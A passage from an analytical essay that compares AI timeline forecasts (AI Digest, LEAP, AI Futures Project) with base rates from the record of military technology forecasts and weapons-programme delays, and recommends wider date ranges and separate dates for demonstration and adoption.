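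Todd considers the leaders of AI companies only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers should have expected anything the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months. An extra year may not matter much to someone planning for 2040, but it is a large error for a six-month forecast. Something that takes 18 months has taken three times as long as promised, while a 30% window allows a delay of less than two months.

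Forecasters also underestimated dangerous capabilities. In the AI Digest survey, the median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025 were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. This is weak evidence about the models themselves, because there were only three questions and OpenAI decided the ratings itself.

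### Use in the economy and in armed forces

Forecasts of revenue were far too low. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the organisers giving them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

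Revenue forecasts were again too low in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Forecasters were closer on how much AI would change work than on AI revenue. Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Most also predicted little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds they were right. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

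There is much less evidence about forecasts of military AI, and nobody seems to have collected dated forecasts of its use and checked them. Strategic Computing delivered its planning software but not its vehicle or its cockpit assistant, and Replicator missed its 2025 target for autonomous systems. Both cases suggest that forecasts were too optimistic, but Replicator fell short in buying and delivering drones, so it is only a partial test of forecasts about AI. O'Hanlon's forecast of AI breakthroughs runs to 2040, so it cannot be fully judged yet. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial AI models, but access alone does not show that AI has changed how they plan or fight.

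Military use of AI could lag behind business use even when both depend on the same model. A company can subscribe to a new model and start work the same day, but an army that wants AI in a weapon must first go through the kind of integration and testing that has delayed other weapons programmes.

### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they define it differently. LEAP defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. LEAP's panellists forecast when most of them would agree that such a system exists.

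The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses two other milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
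|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | By late 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. That implies a chance of about 40% by 2050, and an overall median in the late 2050s. The experts were also uncertain about the date, giving a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on the same assumption.

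The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts quickly. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, gave 2029 as his median date for the full automation of coding. By April he had moved his forecast for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August he gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

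Their main reason was a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends, which gave arrival dates for a superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. METR said the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the lower end, AI would be adding much less to its own progress and the case for 2027 would be weaker. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

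The gap between 2027 and 2050 probably comes mainly from disagreement about how much AI will speed up its own development, and how soon success at research and software will carry over to other kinds of work. Different definitions cannot explain most of the gap, because top-expert-dominating AI is more capable than LEAP's AGI, although it does not have to be for sale or meet a cost limit.

Recent accuracy does not settle whether short or long timelines are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that the scores measure what matters. The forecasters with the shortest timelines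 are also unsure what such measures imply. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear how long a task AI would have to complete on METR's measure before a company could do without its human programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

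## What base rates does the military record give for AI timelines?

The military record gives several very different base rates. If an expert expects an AI capability in ten years, its chance of arriving on time could be close to zero or as high as 87%, depending on which past forecasts we compare it with. The record is a better guide to how uncertain an AI forecast should be than to whether its date is too early or too late.

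### Choosing what to compare

To apply a base rate, a forecaster defines the event, then chooses a reference class, the set of past cases that will supply the rate. The forecaster then calculates how often forecasts in that class were right, or how far off they were, and adjusts the result for known differences between the old cases and the new one.

A forecast of when an AI system will be able to maintain a large software product for three months without human help could refer to when one system passes an independent test, or to when a tenth of software companies rely on such systems. The test is close to what Kott and Perconti required of military technology, while use by companies is closer to fielding. The two events could be several years apart, so a forecaster who doesn't specify which one they mean may use a base rate from the wrong study.

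The choice of reference class can matter even more. Tetlock and colleagues asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Their two lists, which included only plausible candidates, had 42 entries in total. Five of these came true within 25 years, a rate of 12%. If they had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 countries both times, the same five would have given a rate of about 1%. Both rates are accurate, but the 12% rate is the better fit for a country that analysts already suspect of wanting a bomb. Similarly, Kott and Perconti's success rate applies to devices that an informed writer had described in some detail, not to every proposed idea.

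Short-range forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* points out that existential risks often have no similar events to count. AI that outperforms people at every task has no precedent either. A forecaster can instead count how often experts' dates for new technologies were right. That gives a usable number, but it measures how reliable forecasters are, not how hard the technology is to build.

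### One capability, two forecasts

The table applies four rates from the military record to two hypothetical forecasts made in December 2026. One expert predicts that the software-maintaining system will arrive at the end of 2028, and another predicts that it will arrive at the end of 2036.

| Past cases | Rate | Forecast for end of 2028 | Forecast for end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-warfare forecasts of the 1990s | 76% true by the date | 76% chance by the end of 2028 | 76% chance by the end of 2036 |
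| Fye and colleagues' forecasts, up to ten years ahead | 38–39% within the 30% window | 38–39% chance between May 2028 and August 2029 | 38–39% chance between the end of 2033 and the end of 2039 |
| More than 200 weapons programmes, median | 1.15 times the planned duration | April 2029 | Mid-2038 |
| Ten weapons programmes of the 1950s, average | 1.5 times the planned duration | End of 2029 | End of 2041 |

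Each rate is hard to apply to new cases. The 76% comes from forecasts that looked 20 to 30 years ahead, so nobody has measured it at two years or ten. The window rate drops from 38% to 14% between a ten-year forecast and an eleven-year one. One extra year cannot matter that much, so the drop must partly reflect how Fye and colleagues grouped their horizons. The 1950s programmes were planned to take roughly two to six years, so applying their delays to a ten-year forecast is an extrapolation. Their delay ratios also ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, which would put the 2028 forecast anywhere from early 2029 to the end of 2031, and the 2036 forecast between the end of 2037 and the end of 2051.

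The records differ most on whether a capability will arrive by its forecast date. The chance is about three in four based on the land-warfare forecasts, but close to zero based on the ten programmes of the 1950s, since all ten were late. However, four of those ten would pass under window scoring, which is almost the same as Fye and colleagues' rate. The two kinds of forecast may therefore have been about equally good at getting close to the right date, even though by-date scoring makes them look completely different.

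There are two main reasons for this. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast credit if a working version existed anywhere, even an early one, whereas a weapons programme had to deliver one particular system to military units. Managers also have little reason to plan for more time than they need, so programmes seldom finish early. By contrast, a writer who picks 2020 as a convenient date for a book may accidentally allow much more time than the technology needs.

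The first row of the table also contradicts itself. If the chance of arrival is 76% by the end of 2028 and still 76% by the end of 2036, the system has no chance of arriving in the eight years between. The 76% is an average over many technologies, most of them with a single forecast date, so we cannot use it to decide what to believe when two experts give different dates for the same technology.

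A formula that Tetlock and colleagues use for cumulative risk shows how large the contradiction is. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each year, its chance of happening within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 76% chance over ten years works out to about 13% a year and 25% over two years, while a 76% chance over two years works out to 51% a year and 99.9% over ten. Anyone using the by-date rate must first decide how far to trust each expert. The formula also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. If AI development is speeding up, the yearly chance will rise over time, and a 76% chance over ten years would imply less than 25% over the first two.

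### How similar is AI to military technology?

One reason to use the military record is that few other fields have checked many long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti found that most studies of technology forecasts covered only three to five years. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that identified the first superforecasters, covered only one to six months. To judge expert forecasts over ten years or more, researchers have to use whatever records exist, and a large share of them are military.

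AI forecasters are also in a similar position to military forecasters. Most AI timelines come from specialists, many of whom work for organisations that gain money or influence if people expect rapid progress, as weapons contractors and research panels did. In both fields, the stakes are high and governments worry about falling behind a rival. Rivalry can speed up a technology, as it did with the Atlas missile, and distort estimates of what the other side has, as it did during the "missile gap".

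However, a major weapons programme commonly takes two decades, while an AI company can train, test and release a new model within months. AI developers therefore learn much sooner that an approach has failed, and forecasters learn sooner that they were wrong. A weapon also has to survive heat, mud or salt water, and a factory has to build every copy, whereas copying software costs almost nothing.

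A weapon may also have only one possible buyer, which may see no need for it until a war starts. AI companies sell to many businesses and individuals, so the adoption of a useful model doesn't depend on one buyer. Secrecy is a smaller problem with AI, because outsiders can test a model as soon as it is on sale, although they cannot see what companies are still developing. AI also has many measurable trends, in computing power, cost and benchmark scores, which most weapons lacked.

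The largest difference between AI and military technology may be that AI can speed up its own development. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but no weapon did much of the work of inventing its successor. If AI researchers come to rely mainly on AI, forecasts based on military base rates could place later capabilities much too far in the future.

Most of these differences suggest that AI capabilities will arrive sooner than comparable weapons did. But training large models takes data centres, chips and electricity, and construction projects can run late just as weapons programmes do. AI systems bought by armies also face nearly all the obstacles that earlier weapons did.

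### Which part of the record fits best?

Information technology seems the natural category to compare with AI, since AI is software. Forecasts about it scored 0.87 in Kott and Perconti's study, and Albright also found that forecasts of computers and communications did best. Using a stricter test, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest. They could not explain this from their data, and the result for robots is surprising because forecasts of unmanned ground vehicles did so badly.

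This comparison works best for AI capabilities that extend a measured trend, such as the length of software task a model can complete. It works less well for questions about timing, because Albright, like Kott and Perconti, counted technologies that arrived earlier than forecast as successes, and AI capabilities have often arrived earlier than recent forecasts predicted.

Breakthroughs such as the atomic bomb are a better match if a capability depends on a discovery not yet made. Experts' dates for the bomb and the intercontinental missile were nearly worthless before the key findings, but afterwards committees were right to within about three years. AI researchers disagree about whether current methods can reach human-level AI. If they can, the remaining work is mostly engineering, and a forecast of several decades could be far too late. Otherwise, we cannot estimate from two famous successes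 how long the missing discovery will take.

Delays in weapons programmes are a suitable base rate for a company's promise to release a product, or an army's plan to put AI into service. Some evidence suggests that AI schedules slip by about as much as weapons programmes do on average. Events in 2025 took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as in the *AI 2027* scenario. But that is one scenario over one year, so the match could be a coincidence.

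The choice of base rate therefore depends on who made the forecast and what it concerns. If the expert behind the 2028 forecast works for the company building the system, the best starting point is the schedule record, which points to 2029. Testing software requires no production line or trained troops, so the shorter delay, to about April 2029, seems more reasonable than the longer one.

The 2036 forecast is harder to adjust. We might start from 87%, the figure for information technology, and reduce it because the old lists included some very easy statements and the judges used a lenient test. The Army's STAR 21 study supports a larger reduction, since at most 40% of its assessed predictions would count as right if they had to come true by the forecast date. But the recent AI record suggests that forecasts can also be too late. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to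 solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, and it took about three. If the 2036 forecast were wrong by the same proportion, the system would arrive in early 2028, whereas a delay proportional to that of the most delayed 1950s programme would push its arrival to the end of 2051.

A chance of about 60–80% that such a system will pass a test by the end of 2036 seems defensible, but this estimate depends more on judgement than on the military record. The possible adjustments are larger than most of the differences between the base rates.

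### Do old forecasts teach us anything?

In 2019, Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting and gave seven reasons why it was hard to learn from, the first being vague wording. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the atmosphere would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000.

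Even precise forecasts can be hard to check when nobody has kept the right records. A 1980 forecast gave the number of cities that would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers who checked it found no source with figures for exactly that year and had to guess in part.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it impossible to tell a cautious forecaster from an overconfident one. Verbal estimates are a poor substitute for numbers. In 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. According to Open Philanthropy, citing a book by Tetlock and Gardner, the man who wrote those words meant odds of three to one against success.

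Muehlhauser also objected that most studies had no baseline, so a high score might only mean that the forecasts were easy. Forecasters also had weak incentives to be careful because, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check them. He added that very few studies had a design that could show why some forecasts were more accurate than others. Finally, he thought past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people need to make now.

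All seven faults apply to the military record, though not equally. Lack of incentive is less of a problem for programme managers, because their delays eventually become public, but they have a strong incentive to promise early dates. Modern AI forecasts avoid several of these faults, because survey researchers now define the event, ask for probabilities and plan to check the answers. These changes will make the AI record easier to learn from, but today's base rates come from older forecasts, which still have the faults and are now harder to compare with new ones.

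Tetlock and colleagues later showed that a more careful study was possible, and Muehlhauser added a note about their work to his article in 2023. The forecasters in the study found changes to national borders harder to predict than the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine of the 40 border questions (23%) ended in a change within 25 years, and forecasters' errors on border questions grew with the time horizon about two and a half times as fast as their errors on nuclear weapons. How far ahead people can forecast apparently depends on the subject, so a single base rate for long-range forecasts would be misleading even with perfect data.

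Kott and Perconti are more hopeful. They ended their 2018 paper, published before Muehlhauser's review, by arguing that "the long-term future of technology is not unknowable", and they repeated the case in 2025. They found it fairly easy to judge whether a technology had reached a given level of readiness, and easier than judging how widely people had adopted it.

They also cite some encouraging evidence about timing. TechCast, a long-running project, collects experts' forecasts of when 30% of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. At a ten-year horizon, its annual checks gave average errors of +3 and −1 years, which would fall within the 30% window. If errors of that size applied to the 2036 forecast, the system would probably reach widespread use between about 2035 and 2039, a much narrower range than most of the military studies support. But TechCast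 did these checks itself and apparently relied on experts' opinions to decide whether adoption had reached 30%. Neither TechCast's results nor the 76% figure resolves Muehlhauser's objection about baselines.

In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how well thoughtful people predict something like AI, without choosing people famous for having been right. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to check predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files of their essays, interviews and other nonfiction, about a third of what they had written. It rated the difficulty of each prediction, from those that were already generally known to those with no trend to go on.

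Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time on predictions at least 30 years ahead, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Asimov impressed Karnofsky because his correct predictions seemed detailed and far from obvious, but Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record looked really bad. He argued that modern AI forecasters deserve more trust than any of the three, because they survey experts, consider counter-arguments and think about their own uncertainty, while the writers were mostly guessing. He wrote that even a 50% success rate on hard questions would be enough reason to take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history.

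He had already argued for that idea, so he had a stake in the result. He admitted that there was no clear benchmark for a good score and that others might read the same predictions differently. The difficulty ratings were subjective, and he disagreed with one that Arb changed after he had drafted the article. He had read only the abstracts of the studies with overall success rates of 76% and 37%, and he thought those rates were hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were.

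The software engineer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion after checking predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he thinks their record is quite bad overall and that this counts against current attempts to predict the distant future. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a response to Luu's criticism of Karnofsky, suggests that the disagreement comes partly from how Luu evaluates a track record. Without an agreed baseline, neither side can show the other is wrong.

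The military record gives only mixed support to Karnofsky's view that more effort makes forecasts more accurate. Open Philanthropy chose documents for its 2018 study partly because they showed signs of serious effort, and their technology forecasts did better than the long-range forecasts in the earlier Pentagon study. But the forecasts in Gordon and Helmer's elaborate survey succeeded only 18% of the time. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to dismiss AI forecasts, but it is little help with dates, because a prediction can be broadly right and still be off by 20 years.

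### What a forecaster can still use

The strongest practical lesson is to give a wider range of dates. Among Fye and colleagues' forecasts of up to ten years, a margin of 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast date captured the event only about 38% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve centred on that date, the margin would have to be about 2.6 times as wide to capture the event 80% of the time.

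| Forecast | 30% margin | Range with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | May 2028 to August 2029 | Mid-2027 to mid-2030 |
| End of 2036 | End of 2033 to end of 2039 | Early 2029 to late 2044 |

Even these ranges probably end too soon, because a bell curve doesn't include the chance that a technology never arrives. About 44% of the forecasts in the 2018 study had not come true when the analysts checked them. For horizons of 11 years or more, where the success rate was 14%, the same calculation gives a margin of more than twice the horizon, so the range would begin before the expert made the forecast. For forecasts that far ahead, it may be more honest to give an earliest plausible date and a probability that the technology never arrives than a range.

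Agreement among many experts is not a good reason to narrow the range, because averaging a thousand answers removes individual mistakes but leaves any error that most of the experts share. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns that long-range forecasts often share the same sources of error. The pandemic, for example, probably upset predictions made in 2015 on many subjects. AI forecasts similarly depend on a few shared assumptions about investment, chip supply and whether current methods will keep improving.

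Forecasters should also give separate dates for a successful demonstration and for regular use. Kott and Perconti argued that technical progress and the political and military events that bring a weapon into use "deserve to be forecasted separately". The Navy's MQ-25 drone, for example, needs about three times as long to enter service as its prototype took to refuel a fighter in flight. If the software-maintaining system passed a test at the end of 2028 and an army took three times as long to put it into service, it would enter service at the end of 2032. A small company might start using the same system within weeks, so a single arrival date would mislead at least one of the two users.

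The last adjustment is for capabilities that nobody has listed. Reviewers of STAR 21 considered the topics that its committees had got about right, underestimated or missed, and marked 26 as most important to the Army. The committees had missed 12 of those 26 completely. Hindsight probably inflates that share, but an organisation preparing for AI should not assume that a list of ten expected capabilities covers most of what will matter. It can keep some money and staff uncommitted, and ask people outside the field what is missing. It can also revise the list every few months. Frequent revision was of little use to an army whose next tank was 20 years away, but AI changes quickly enough to justify it.
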